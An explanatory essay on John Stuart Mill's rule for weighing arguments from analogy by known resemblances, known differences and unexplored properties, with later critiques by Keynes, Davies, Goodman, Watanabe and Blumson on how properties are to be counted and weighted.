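# Mill's rule for judging arguments from analogy: known resemblances, known differences and what is still unknown

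## What Mill meant by an argument from analogy

In an argument from analogy, someone concludes that because two things are alike in some respects, a further fact about one is probably true of the other. For example, a gardener whose lavender thrives in dry soil expects a similar-looking shrub to tolerate dry soil too, without knowing what makes lavender so hardy. Some arguments of this kind are nearly as good as proof, and others are worthless. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a rule for telling them apart in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843). His rule is to judge an argument by how far the two things are known to agree, how far they are known to differ, and how much about them nobody has yet examined.

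The book is a treatise on evidence, and Mill called logic the science of proof. A surgeon has to learn from experience which symptoms point to a violent death, and logic can only be used to judge whether that experience is enough to support the surgeon's rule. McRae (1974), in *Mill's System of Logic*, describes the book as an attempt to do for arguments from experience what Aristotle had done for deduction. Scarre (1986), in *Logic and reality in the philosophy of John Stuart Mill*, stresses that Mill also wanted to show that all knowledge, including mathematics, comes from experience rather than from truths innate to the mind. The chapter on analogy is the twentieth of Book III, the part on induction. It comes after Mill's account of the better methods, and an inquirer turns to analogy when those cannot be used.

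### Complete induction

Mill defined analogy by what it lacks compared with a complete induction. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Mill called an induction complete when somebody has established, by comparing instances with due care, that one property, or set of properties, invariably goes with another. He set out a group of experimental methods for making such comparisons, and McRae notes that they went into almost every later textbook that deals with induction. Two of these methods matter for analogy.

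To use the Method of Agreement, an investigator collects cases in which an effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they share. Suppose six guests fall ill after a wedding. They sat at different tables, drank different things and came from different towns, and the only dish all six ate was the mussels. The mussels are then the likely cause. As Mill pointed out, the method has a weakness because one effect can have several causes. Two of the six may have caught a virus on the train, in which case the mussels would explain only the other four illnesses.

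The Method of Difference compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one, where the effect occurs in one case and not in the other. For example, if a desk lamp will not light, and it lights after its owner changes only the bulb, then the old bulb was at fault. Even this inference assumes that something must have caused the lamp to light, an assumption Mill makes explicit in the chapter after the one on analogy. If something did, the cause can only be the one thing the owner changed.

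In an argument from analogy, two cases resemble each other and a fact is known about one of them, but no comparison of instances has shown that the fact is connected to the resemblance.

### Two senses of the word

Mill complained that people used no word more loosely than "analogy", and he distinguished two meanings. The older one came from mathematicians, who used the word for a proportion, such as "two is to four as five is to ten". Richard Whately, who wrote a standard logic textbook of the time, kept to this meaning and defined analogy as a resemblance of relations. A country that has founded colonies is their "mother country" in this sense. A colony has little in common with a child, but its relation to the founding country is roughly that of a child to a parent. Someone who infers that colonies owe the mother country obedience because children owe it to their parents is arguing from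 a resemblance of relations.

Mill saw nothing inherently weak in that kind of argument. Its strength depends on whether the shared relation is the one from which the conclusion follows. A defender of the claim about colonies would have to say what in parenthood creates a duty of obedience (perhaps long dependence on the parent's care) and then show that colonies stand in that relation to the founding country. The argument would then have the force of a complete induction, and Mill thought the same of an argument from the management of joint-stock companies to the government of nations. People say that a defender who can't show this has failed to prove the analogy, and Mill noticed that the phrase implies nobody can resist the argument once the analogy is proved.

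In its more common meaning, "analogy" covers any argument from resemblance that falls short of a complete induction, whether the resemblance is in relations or in ordinary properties such as size, colour or chemical make-up. Mill's three-part rule applies to analogy in this sense. This sense includes more kinds of resemblance than Whately's definition, but it excludes complete inductions. An argument about colonies could be both an analogy in Whately's sense and a rigorous induction, whereas in the more common sense it would stop being an analogy once the link between the resemblance and the conclusion was proved.

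### The formula, and why it fits every inference from experience

Mill reduced the argument to a formula: A and B agree in one or more properties; *m* is true of A; therefore *m* is true of B. A is the better-known thing, here called the source case. B is the less-known thing that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, here called the target case. *m* is the inferred property, which people know to be true of A and infer to be true of B.

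The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a fitting example. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in chemical structure to morphine, for their power to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously observed only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Morphine is A, meperidine is B, and the power to relieve pain can stand for *m*. The agreements are the similar structure and the curled tail. The argument can be made without knowing how the curled tail is related to pain relief.

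Modern accounts keep nearly the same form. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differs mainly in allowing the conclusion that the target has the inferred property "or some feature similar to it". Mill's formula doesn't allow this, so anyone using it has to describe *m* in terms general enough for the target to share. For example, *m* could be "relieves pain", but not "relieves pain at exactly this dose", because a different drug can't be expected to work at the same dose.

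Immediately after stating the formula, Mill remarked that it does not single out analogy, since "this type will serve for all reasoning from experience". The reason is his general theory of inference. The Duke of Wellington was alive when Mill first published the book, and nobody doubted that he would one day die. A traditional logician would derive this conclusion from the premise that all men are mortal. Mill objected that whoever accepts that premise has already accepted that the Duke is mortal, so the premise cannot be the evidence for it. The evidence is that John, Thomas and a great many other people have died. The inference therefore goes from a number of individuals to one more who resembles them. McRae calls this thesis, that all inference is from particulars to particulars, the most important in Mill's logic of experience. Godden (2017), in *Mill on logic*, even describes induction,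 as Mill understood it, as a kind of analogical reasoning.

The argument about the Duke looks just like the argument about the drug when both are written out in letters. The people who have died are A, the Duke is B, being human is the agreement and mortality is *m*. But vast and varied experience has shown that being human and dying always go together, whereas nobody had yet made any comparison linking a curled tail to pain relief when the argument about the drug was made. Once researchers had given meperidine to rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people, and found that it relieved their pain, they no longer needed to argue from morphine. So the wording of an argument doesn't show whether it is an analogy or a complete induction. That depends on the evidence for the link, so the answer can change from one year to the next.

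The thesis about particulars has exceptions. Godden cites a counterexample of Scarre's in which a statute gives the vote to every citizen over eighteen, Jim is a citizen over eighteen, and so Jim may vote. Here the general statement comes first, because a person can learn it by reading the statute without examining any voters. This weakens Mill's claim about deduction as a whole. It weakens his remark about analogy much less, since that remark concerned reasoning from experience, and a drug's effects, unlike Jim's right to vote, are not created by a law that we can look up.

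### Ultimate and derivative properties

To explain why agreement in one property is any reason to expect agreement in another when nobody knows of a connection between them, Mill distinguishes two sorts of property. A derivative property results from one or more other properties of the thing, while an ultimate property does not result from any other. Mill's chapter on extending laws to new cases, just before the one on analogy, contains an example of something derivative. Day and night alternate on a planet because the planet is opaque, it turns on its axis, and a single sun shines on it. If the rotation stopped or there were a second sun, the alternation might cease, though no law of nature would have changed.

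An argument from analogy supposes that *m* is derivative, meaning that it depends on something in A, though the arguer does not know what. A resemblance between A and B can then be evidence about *m* in two ways. If they share an ultimate property, they also share whatever results from it, which may include *m*. If they share a derivative property, like the curled tail, there is reason to suspect that it results from the same ultimate property in both, and so to expect that property's other results in both. Mill says that B would certainly have *m* if it matched A in every ultimate property, and each established resemblance brings the case somewhat nearer to that limit.

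By either route, a resemblance gives only some reason to expect *m*, and how much reason is a separate matter. Mill concedes that different ultimate properties sometimes produce the same derivative one, so a shared effect is an uncertain sign of a shared source. The other route is uncertain because most derivative properties need several conditions together. In the example of day and night, a planet lit by the sun that always kept the same face towards it would share one of the necessary conditions with the earth but still not have day and night. An advantage of the argument is that we can use it without identifying the ultimate properties, as long as we suppose that *m* depends on some of them.

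Mill said each resemblance adds "some degree of probability", but he changed his mind about what probability is. In the first edition of his book, when discussing the calculation of chances, he held that two events are equally probable only if experience has shown that they happen equally often. By the seventh edition, of 1868, he had withdrawn this. He now held that the probability of an event is "a mere name for the degree of ground" that a person has for expecting it, and that it can differ from one person to another depending on what each knows.

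This revision comes two chapters before the one on analogy, but it affects how we read the rule. On the view Mill gave up, we could call an analogical conclusion probable only if we had some record of how often things that agree in certain respects also agree in another. On the view he adopted, the probability measures the evidence in hand. Two people who know different things about B can then both be right in giving different answers, and either answer may change when someone examines B more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly takes Mill as a classic case of treating the support an analogy gives as a matter of degree. It contrasts this with the view that a good analogy shows only that a hypothesis is worth investigating.

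### The three-part rule

To judge an argument from analogy, Mill compares "the extent of ascertained resemblance" first with the known differences and then with the size of what he calls the "unexplored region". "Ascertained" here means that somebody has established the resemblance, rather than guessed at it or assumed it. The argument is better the more the source and target cases are known to agree, and worse the more they are known to differ or the more about them remains unexamined.

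John Maynard Keynes later introduced terms that roughly match these three quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and his negative analogy of the known differences. His neutral analogy consists of facts accepted about the source case whose counterparts in the target case are still an open question. The neutral analogy is narrower than Mill's unexplored region. Before anyone tested meperidine on people, the neutral analogy included every known effect of morphine that nobody had yet looked for in the new drug, while the unexplored region also included whatever nobody had noticed about morphine itself.

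Mill's rule involves two separate comparisons, and an argument can do well in one but badly in the other. Two cases may agree in nearly everything people have checked, even though people have checked almost nothing. Mill made this complaint about reasoning from the earth to the other planets, as the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had done in arguing that they might be inhabited.

Mill did not lay the rule out as a procedure. The chapter does contain the materials for one, and a person who wanted to apply it would have to do five things:

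1. Screen the properties. Throw out any that evidence has already shown to have nothing to do with *m*, and keep those whose connection with *m* is still unknown. If one of them turns out to have a proven and invariable link with *m*, the argument has become an induction and no longer needs the rule.
2. List what is left, with the known differences between A and B as well as the known agreements.
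3. Weigh the agreements against the differences. Mill held that a known difference counts against B's having *m* in the same way that a known agreement counts in favour.
4. Allow for the unknown, by asking how large a share of the two cases the list covers and lowering one's confidence to match. Mill attached a number to a conclusion only once in the chapter, odds of nine to one where nine in ten of the known properties agree.
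5. Decide what the result is good for. When B's circumstances are very close to those of cases already observed, Mill calls it an adjacent case, and the conclusion may be probable enough to rely on until someone can do better. A weaker analogy can still suggest which experiment to try.

Properties that have no bearing on *m* have to be removed from the list first, because any that remain will be counted as agreements or differences and distort the comparison.

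## Deciding which properties may be counted

Suppose the gardener arguing from her lavender to a new shrub lists everything the two plants have in common. Both have narrow leaves and woody stems, both came in plastic pots, and she bought both on a Saturday. Mill would have her cross out whatever she knows has nothing to do with surviving in dry soil, and he named two ways of finding that out. One is elimination, by comparing cases. If lavender that came in clay pots does just as well in her dry bed, she can cross out the pots. The other is deduction from what people already know. She can cross out the Saturday without an experiment, because there is no known way for the day of purchase to affect how a plant copes with drought.

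If she has to strike out every resemblance, the argument is, in Mill's phrase, "put out of court". Proof that narrow-leaved plants are always hardy would turn the argument into a complete induction. Mill's rule applies to resemblances whose connection with the inferred property *m* is unknown.

Mill counted properties connected with *m* by any law, as well as its causes. To remove a property from the list, we therefore have to show that it is neither a cause nor a sign of *m*. A curled tail does not relieve pain, but it could be a sign that meperidine does. A pharmacologist who considered only causes might have struck it out too soon.

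Mill also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a property from the list. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse reversed this in 1966, accepting an analogy only where the known resemblances are causally related to *m* in the source case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her condition is too strict. It excludes every analogy in mathematics, where there are no causal relations, and arguments that rest on a strong correlation whose cause is unknown. Mill's screening allows both, but it also keeps many properties that will turn out not to matter.

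### Proving that a resemblance is material

Mill uses an argument for representative government to illustrate a resemblance that might be proved decisive. It holds that because joint-stock companies are best managed by a committee chosen by the shareholders, a nation is best governed by an assembly elected by the people. In both cases, a few people manage affairs in which many others also have a stake, and Parliament need not resemble a board of directors in other ways. Mill called a resemblance "material" if everything that matters to the question depends on it. A defender of this argument would have to show that management by a few, with its consequences, is the main factor in whether an administration is good or bad.

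A defender of the analogy might argue that putting a few elected managers in charge has the same consequences in a company as in a nation. The managers can enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, and the others can restrain them by voting them out. A critic could answer that shareholders mostly want a return on their money and can sell their shares if they don't get it, while citizens want many things that conflict, and few can leave. The defender can accept these differences but has to show that they affect the quality of government less than the shared arrangement does.

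Mill did not say that anyone had shown this, and later in the *System* he explained why it would be hard. He argued that every part of a society's condition influences every other part, so the same cause can have different effects in different nations. He advised reasoning from the laws of human nature and then checking the result against observation.

In his late essay "Theism", Mill asked whether the argument from design also rests on a material resemblance. The argument is that living things resemble things people make, and so must have had an intelligent maker too. William Paley had compared them to a watch, which Mill thought made the case look stronger than it is. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island infers that a person left it there, but only because they already know that people make watches. A footprint would justify the same inference even though it isn't designed.

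Even so, Mill held that the design argument is more than an analogy. The resemblance it relies on is that many parts work together for an end, and experience has shown a real connection between that feature and intelligence. He took the eye as his test case and applied the Method of Agreement. Apart from what all the animal's organs share, the parts of an eye have little in common except that they help it to see. There are far too many eyes for chance to have put the parts together each time, so whatever did must have some causal connection with sight.

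Mill was less sure of the next step, from a connection with sight to a mind that planned for sight. The survival of the fittest could also explain the connection, since animals that saw slightly better would tend to outlive the rest. He found this theory startling but not absurd, and judged that intelligence was still the more probable explanation on the knowledge of his day. Biologists have since established that natural selection produces such organs, so parts working together for an end are no longer proof of a planner. Mill was therefore too generous when he classed the argument as an induction rather than an analogy. A property may go with *m* in every source case examined (every watch, pump and telescope) and still have a different origin in the target case.

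### Why each remaining resemblance is supposed to help

Mill says "there can be no doubt" that every resemblance left after this screening makes it more probable that B has *m*. He reasons that *m* depends on something in A, so if B shared all of A's ultimate properties, it would certainly have *m*, and each resemblance brings B closer to a complete match.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is attractive. Suppose the gardener has four candidates for what makes lavender hardy: narrow leaves, woody stems, deep roots and oily sap. She believes that exactly one of them is responsible and has no reason to favour any. She thinks the shrub is as likely as not to have each property she hasn't yet checked. Before she checks anything, the chance that the shrub has the responsible property is 1/2. If she finds that it has narrow leaves, the chance rises to 5/8, and if she then finds that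 it has woody stems, the chance rises to 3/4. If the shrub turns out to have all four properties, the chance is 1, as it should be for a complete match.

These results depend on her assumption that the lavender's hardiness comes from something on her list. If a leaking pipe is keeping the lavender alive, no likeness between the plants is evidence of hardiness.

She also assumed that the candidates are independent, so that finding narrow leaves didn't change the chance of deep roots. If they aren't independent, a resemblance can count against the conclusion. Suppose that half of all plants have narrow leaves and half have deep roots, but that only one narrow-leaved plant in ten has deep roots. Suppose too that she is 80% sure lavender owes its hardiness to its roots and 20% sure it owes it to its leaves. Before she looks at the shrub, the chance that it has the responsible property is 50%.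 After she sees that its leaves are narrow, the chance falls to 28%, which is the 20% for the leaves plus a tenth of the 80% for the roots. The leaves are a real resemblance, and she has no grounds for excluding them, even though finding them makes the conclusion less likely.

Mill would answer that nature is not usually like this. He held that each resemblance is a reason to expect an indefinite number of others, because properties that result from the same ultimate property occur together. If so, resemblances will strengthen an argument from analogy on average, but that does not justify Mill's "no doubt" that every single one does.

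John Maynard Keynes tried to state the assumption the argument needs. He called it the Principle of the Limitation of Independent Variety. It holds that no object is so complex that its qualities fall into infinitely many groups, each able to exist without the others. If properties come in a limited number of bundles, a shared property has some chance of being in the same bundle as *m*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Keynes could then show, with some further assumptions, that known resemblances raise the probability of the conclusion when there are no known differences. Hesse pointed out that on Keynes's account a significant known difference leaves the probability unchanged. Since we know of differences between almost any two cases we might compare, Keynes's result is of little practical help to Mill.

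An argument from analogy also assumes that A's having *m* does not make B less likely to have it. In *Analogy*, Davies (1985) imagines an audience of three brown-haired people, two named Jones and one named Smith. Any given member has a two in three chance of being a Jones, but once we identify another member as a Jones, that chance falls to one in two. Most properties are not limited in this way, but some are. For example, one runner's winning the gold medal is no reason to think that a very similar runner in the same race won it too.

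### The same resemblance, two different conclusions

Todd Davies objected more generally to Mill's principle, which he called the "Similarity Principle". A car park outside a Ford factory might be full of new cars of the same model, body and colour. If one of them has a 2.3-litre engine, the next one very likely does too. But if one has a wad of paper on its back seat, we don't expect to find paper in the next. The two cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't be what makes the first inference good.

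Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, made the same point with birds. If we examine one red robin and find that its legs are longer than its beak, we can expect the same of the next red robin. But if the first bird also has a scratch on its beak, we have no reason to expect a scratch on the second. In both inferences, the only similarity we know of is that both birds are red robins. Davies added that a better measure of similarity would not help if it did not depend on what we want to infer.

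Mill can reply that his screening does take account of which property *m* is being inferred. Scratches come from accidents in the life of a single bird, and anyone who knows this will strike "is a red robin" from the list of resemblances when *m* is a scratch, but keep it when *m* is a bodily proportion. So Mill would weigh a different list for each inference, and the list for the scratch would be empty.

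When Davies quoted Mill in 1985, he left out the passage on which this reply rests, where Mill excludes properties known to be unconnected with *m*. An ellipsis replaces it, between Mill's statement of the argument and the sentence saying that "every such resemblance" adds some probability. The word "such" refers back to the omitted passage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the same sentence with the exclusion restored in square brackets.

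The reply works, but it makes the rule depend on what we already know about the things compared. One of Peter Achinstein's examples, discussed in the same encyclopedia entry, compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" follows the same rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among lines. Each swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines are. Mill's screening removes this resemblance, but it relies on our knowledge of swans and lines to do so, since no general formula would remove it.

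The same goes for the robins. A visitor who knew nothing about how birds grow or get scratched could not exclude any properties from the count, and would have to treat both inferences alike. Mill could accept this, because on his later view of probability the visitor has equal grounds for the two conclusions. But then the difference between the good inference and the bad one depends on knowledge about which properties go together, as Davies maintained, and little on the amount of resemblance.

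The good inference about robins also fits awkwardly into Mill's scheme. We know from experience of many other species that birds of one species have roughly the same proportions. This does not prove a link between being a robin and having legs longer than one's beak, since a person who had never seen a robin could not say which was longer. But the connection is hardly unknown either, because we know that a bird's species determines which is longer, even if we do not know which it is for robins.

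### Determination rules

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell gave knowledge of this sort an exact form. They asked what we would have to add to the premises of an analogy to make its conclusion follow. The added knowledge must be enough, together with the premises, to establish the conclusion, and they called finding such knowledge the justification problem. It must also not be enough without the source case, which would then be unnecessary, and they called this the non-redundancy problem. A general law such as "every car of this type is worth $3,500" meets the first requirement but fails the second.

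In their example, John and Bob each own a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. If John's car is red, it doesn't follow that Bob's is. Bob may have had no idea what his car was worth. What he did know is that the make, model, design, engine, condition and year of a car determine its value. A determination rule expresses this kind of dependence. Where F stands for one set of features and G for another, it has the form:

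for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

The rule is that any two things that agree in F also agree in G, where F is the list of six features and G is the value. The two cars agree in all six features, so they have the same value, and since John's is worth $3,500, Bob's is too. This deduction is valid, so it meets the demand for justification. It also depends on the price of John's car, because the rule doesn't include a price. No such rule is true of colour, since cars that agree in all six features come in several colours.

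When the question has a yes-or-no answer, the simpler rule is that either everything with property P has property Q or nothing with P does. For example, Davies suggests we might assume that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge have to pay a toll or none do. On that assumption, seeing one driver pay the toll is enough to conclude that all the others have to pay it too.

Davies himself pointed out that, under this definition, the colour of a man's shirt "determines" how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number never changes and so is the same whenever the shirt colour is the same. He therefore defined relevance separately. A feature is relevant to G if it belongs to some set of features that determines G, and the set would no longer determine G without it. The shirt's colour fails this test, but a car's engine is relevant to its value if two cars that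 are otherwise alike can differ in value because their engines differ.

This test of which properties to strike out is more exact than Mill's, but applying it takes more knowledge. Determination rules also have the advantage that adding an irrelevant feature to F does no harm, provided the two cases agree in it, because the other features still determine G. Under Mill's rule, an irrelevant agreement that is not struck out counts in favour of the conclusion.

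Many determination rules have exceptions. Nationality determines native language fairly well, but not in Switzerland, India or Canada. For such cases Davies proposed a statistical version, which he called uniformity. Roughly, it is the probability that two things that agree in F also agree in G, averaged over the values of F. He imagines someone on a desert island who sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species and wonders whether the next bird of that species will be green. Suppose she knows ten other species. In nine of them, two birds of the same species match in colour 95% of the time. In the tenth, which is by far the most common, they match only 20% of the time. Averaging over the species gives 87.5%. If she averaged over pairs of birds instead, and nine pairs in ten came from the common species, she would get 27.5%. Davies preferred the average over species here, because she has met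 a new species and wants to know how species behave. He would also give more weight to species of which she has seen a good sample. She can then infer a lot from one green bird, even though she has never seen another of its species.

Weitzenfeld had already argued in *Valid Reasoning by Analogy* (1984) that analogies are valid deductions from a premise about shared structure, and that this premise is often uncertain. On this view, any doubt about the conclusion is really doubt about the premise.

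But we often have no such premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pharmacologists who argue from morphine to meperidine do not know all the factors that bear on a drug's effects, let alone a rule connecting them. A main reason for testing drugs on animals is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Stating and defending a determination rule here would be at least as hard as defending the analogy itself. Davies had raised a similar difficulty for Weitzenfeld in 1985. Each of us infers that other people have minds because they behave as we do. Davies found this inference convincing even though he thought he knew that the similarities between himself and others do not determine whether they have minds.

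Determination rules therefore do not replace Mill's rule. Someone who knows that F determines G has, in Mill's terms, already established a link and does not need to weigh resemblances. Schaumann had not established such a link when he first saw the mice's tails curl. Russell separately analysed how far similarity alone can make a conclusion probable. But someone in Schaumann's position must first decide which properties to count, and some philosophers have argued that any two things have equally many properties in common.

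## Listing the properties without miscounting them

Mill's rule compares how far two cases agree with how far they differ, so anyone who uses it has to count or measure their properties. Mill gave no method for doing this. He wrote of one thing agreeing with another in nine out of ten of its known properties, as though properties came in ready-made units.

Mill's comparison of the moon with the earth shows that the number of differences depends on how we divide them. Among the differences, he noted that the side of the moon facing us has no atmosphere to speak of, no clouds and "(it is therefore concluded) no water". We could count these as three differences. But nobody had searched the moon for water; astronomers inferred that it had none because they saw no clouds, so listing water adds no new observation. Clouds can't form without air either, so we could just as well count a single difference,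 the lack of air. Or we could split the lack of air into no oxygen, no nitrogen, no wind, no rain and no sound, and count five.

Mill himself merged some properties when he listed the agreements. He made a single entry for the fact that the moon consists of matter that gravitates and "all the various laws resulting from that property". On the same principle, he could have made a single entry for the lack of air and everything that results from it. Or he could have split gravitation up and counted falling stones, swinging pendulums and settling dust as separate agreements. Either policy would be consistent, but splitting one side of the list while merging the other biases the comparison.

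How often to count a difference is a separate question from how much it matters. For example, a lack of water might rule out life as we know it even if it is counted only once.

### Counting one fact several times

The simplest kind of double counting happens when one property has two names. Every figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa, so "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to exactly the same shapes. Ben Blumson points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) that anyone who lists both as similarities between two shapes counts one similarity twice.

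We can catch that mistake by logic alone, but we need more than logic to recognise properties that go together because they have the same cause. Mill's example is high tide, which arrives at opposite points of the globe at the same moment because the sun and moon produce both tides. Someone comparing the earth with another planet might list the two tides as separate features, and would need to know what causes tides to see that they belong together.

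Counting the effects of one cause separately can reverse the result. Suppose a baker whose shop does well in one town is considering opening a branch in another. Both towns have a university, many residents in their twenties, many rented flats, many cyclists, and cafés that stay open late. Unlike the first town, the second has low wages, two rival bakeries and no railway station. That makes five agreements and three differences. If the odds follow the share of known properties that agree, as in Mill's example of nine in ten, they are five to three in favour of the new shop. But suppose the university is the reason for the young residents, the flats, the bicycles and the late cafés. If the baker groups these under the university, the same facts give one agreement and three differences, and the odds are three to one against.

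The grouped count is better here, because anyone who knows that a town has a university would expect the other four things anyway. But when the cause is still unknown, each of its effects can add evidence. A doctor might compare a new patient with an earlier one who had measles and then developed an ear infection. If the new patient has the same rash, fever and cough, each symptom makes it more likely that he has measles too, and therefore that his ears are at risk. Once a blood test confirms measles, the symptoms give no further reason to expect an ear infection, unless one of them can itself affect the ears. Several effects of a suspected cause are therefore stronger evidence than one, but no stronger than finding the cause itself.

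Most people who argue from analogy are in the same position as the doctor before the blood test. Schaumann was too when he first saw the mice's tails curl. If he had also noted that the tails went stiff and formed an S, he would have had reason to suspect that all three observations described one effect, but he could not have been sure.

### Why any two things can share equally many properties

Someone who grouped every effect under its cause would still have to decide which properties may go on the list. Davies objected that one can invent endless shared properties for any two cases, such as lying at some distance from a given point in space or having a different number of letters from the word "green". He quoted the logician Hugues Leblanc's remark that rules for counting a thing's features "are (to say the least) still wanting".

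The American philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this complaint into arithmetic in an essay of 1972, "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He assumed that every set of things defines a property, namely the property of belonging to that set. Imagine a universe that contains only a raven, a magpie and a writing desk. It has seven sets with at least one member, and so seven properties:

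| Property of belonging to the set | Raven | Magpie | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| raven | yes | no | no |
| magpie | no | yes | no |
| desk | no | no | yes |
| raven and magpie | yes | yes | no |
| raven and desk | yes | no | yes |
| magpie and desk | no | yes | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes |

The raven and the magpie share two properties: they belong to the set of the two birds and to the set of all three things. But the raven and the desk also share two properties, and so do the magpie and the desk.

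The same thing happens in a universe of any size. Suppose there are *n* things and we pick any two. A set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 things, so there are 2^(*n*−2) such sets. In a universe of ten things, any two share 256 of the 1,023 properties. Each of the two things also has 2^(*n*−2) properties that the other lacks, so they share exactly a third of the properties that at least one of them has. If we also count the properties that both lack as agreements, the share rises, but by the same amount for every pair. If we counted properties this way, Mill's rule would not rank any analogy above another.

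The assumption that every set defines a property is a large one, and Satosi Watanabe had reached the same result in the 1960s without it. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Watanabe counted predicates. A predicate, such as "is white", is what remains of a sentence when we take out a name. He let predicates combine through "and", "or" and "not", and treated two predicates as one if each implies the other.

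Blumson illustrates the idea with a die. There are six complete descriptions of the number it lands on, from "lands one" to "lands six". Any other predicate about the number picks out some of these six. For example, "lands even" picks out two, four and six. Since a predicate can include or leave out each of the six descriptions, there are 2^6, or 64, predicates. A throw of two shares 16 of them with a throw of four, including "lands even", and 16 with a throw of five, including "lands two or five". The formula is the same as Goodman's, except that *n* is now the number of complete descriptions instead of the number of things.

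To get from this theorem to the conclusion that all pairs are equally alike, we need several assumptions:

- Every combination of predicates stands for a property, including "lands two or five".
- Each property counts the same, and the degree of resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't.
- The two things differ in at least one predicate. Two throws of two satisfy all the same predicates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.
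- The number of complete descriptions is finite. If it is infinite, the proof needs further assumptions about joining infinitely many predicates, and the shared proportion has no definite value. Blumson doesn't think this offers a way out, since the absurd result already follows for a single die.

Mill might answer that his rule covers only ascertained properties, and that nobody has ascertained most of those in Goodman's universe. But anyone who ascertains a few properties also learns many others. Suppose the gardener knows whether each of several plants has narrow leaves, woody stems and deep roots. These three questions allow eight complete descriptions, and so 256 predicates. A plant that differs from lavender only in its roots shares 64 of them with lavender, and so does a plant that differs in its leaves, stems and roots. She knows that these shared predicates apply, because they follow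 from what she has observed. So if her own list puts the two plants at different distances from lavender, that is because she chose to write down three properties and leave out the rest.

### Counting only real properties

No gardener would list "has narrow leaves or is a teapot", and a natural reply is that such phrases don't stand for real properties. The philosopher Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra answered Watanabe this way. If "red" and "square" stand for real properties, it doesn't follow that "red or not square" does. But it is hard to say which predicates do stand for real properties, and Blumson argues that several otherwise attractive answers lead back to the absurd conclusion.

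One answer is that a property is real only if something has it. This rules out "travels faster than light", but not any property that two existing things share, so the number each pair shares doesn't change. Another answer is that only complete descriptions stand for real properties. Each thing then has exactly one property, and two different things share none.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held a less extreme view. He rejected properties formed with "not" or "or", but accepted those formed with "and" as long as something has them. Following a 1986 argument by John Bacon, Blumson shows that this view allows each thing only one property. Suppose a tile is red and square, and that being red and being square are both real properties. Since the tile has both, being red and square is a real property too. But "red" means the same as "red, or red and square", which joins two real properties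 with "or". Armstrong doesn't allow that unless the two are the same property, so being red would have to be the same property as being red and square. By the same reasoning, being square would also have to be the same property as being red and square, so being red and being square would be one property.

Blumson also considers the suggestion that physics will supply the list of properties, such as mass and charge. These are little help in comparing everyday things, since the charge on their electrons doesn't explain why two plants look alike.

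He doesn't claim to have refuted every theory of real properties, and a defender could escape the argument about the tile by also rejecting properties formed with "and". We would count only simple properties, as most people do when listing properties. But which properties are simple depends on the words we start with. Lavender has narrow leaves and woody stems, thrift (a seaside plant) has narrow leaves and soft stems, and a hosta has broad leaves and soft stems. If we count narrow leaves and woody stems, lavender agrees with thrift in one property and with the hosta in none. Suppose we call a plant "paired" if it has both narrow leaves and woody stems, or neither. Lavender and the hosta are paired, and thrift is not. If we count being paired and having woody stems instead, lavender agrees with the hosta in one property and with thrift in none.

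Whether "paired" counts as a compound of the other two properties depends on which words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "paired" and "woody" would say that "narrow-leaved" is the compound, meaning "both paired and woody, or neither". Goodman's invented word "grue" raises a related problem. An emerald is grue if someone has examined it and it is green, or if nobody has examined it yet and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, yet nobody expects the next one to be blue. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presents a theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling, and traces both to logic and language.

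We have good reasons to prefer "narrow-leaved" to "paired". Narrow leaves lose less water, and botanists can explain how leaves come to be narrow, whereas no single process makes a plant paired. But we would have to learn these facts about plants before we could draw up the list.

### Weighting the properties

Blumson's own solution is to accept all the properties but give them different weights. Giving real properties a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero would produce the same results as a theory that counts only real properties, but the weights can also fall in between. The proposal works whether some properties are objectively more natural than others, as the philosopher David Lewis thought, or their importance depends on us, as Goodman thought.

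Blumson also sets limits on the weights. He rates how peculiar a property is from zero to one, and defines its weight as one minus its peculiarity. A property that everything has gets a peculiarity of one, so it carries no weight. If two properties can't both belong to the same thing, the peculiarity of having one or the other must be at least the sum of their peculiarities. "Red or green" may therefore weigh less than "red". Blumson says "at least" because, with an exact sum, if red were as peculiar as yellow and orange as peculiar as purple, "red or orange" would have to weigh the same as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look alike and yellow and purple things don't.

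For the raven, the magpie and the desk, we can give a weight of 0.9 to each property that only one of them has, 0.6 to the property that only the two birds share, 0.1 to each property that the desk shares with just one bird, and zero to the property all three share. These weights are within Blumson's limits. The properties that the raven or the magpie has add up to 2.6, and the two birds share 0.6 of that, or 23%. The total for the raven and the desk is also 2.6, but they share only 0.1, or 4%. This is the result we wanted, but we got it because we already believed that being a bird matters more than being either a raven or a desk.

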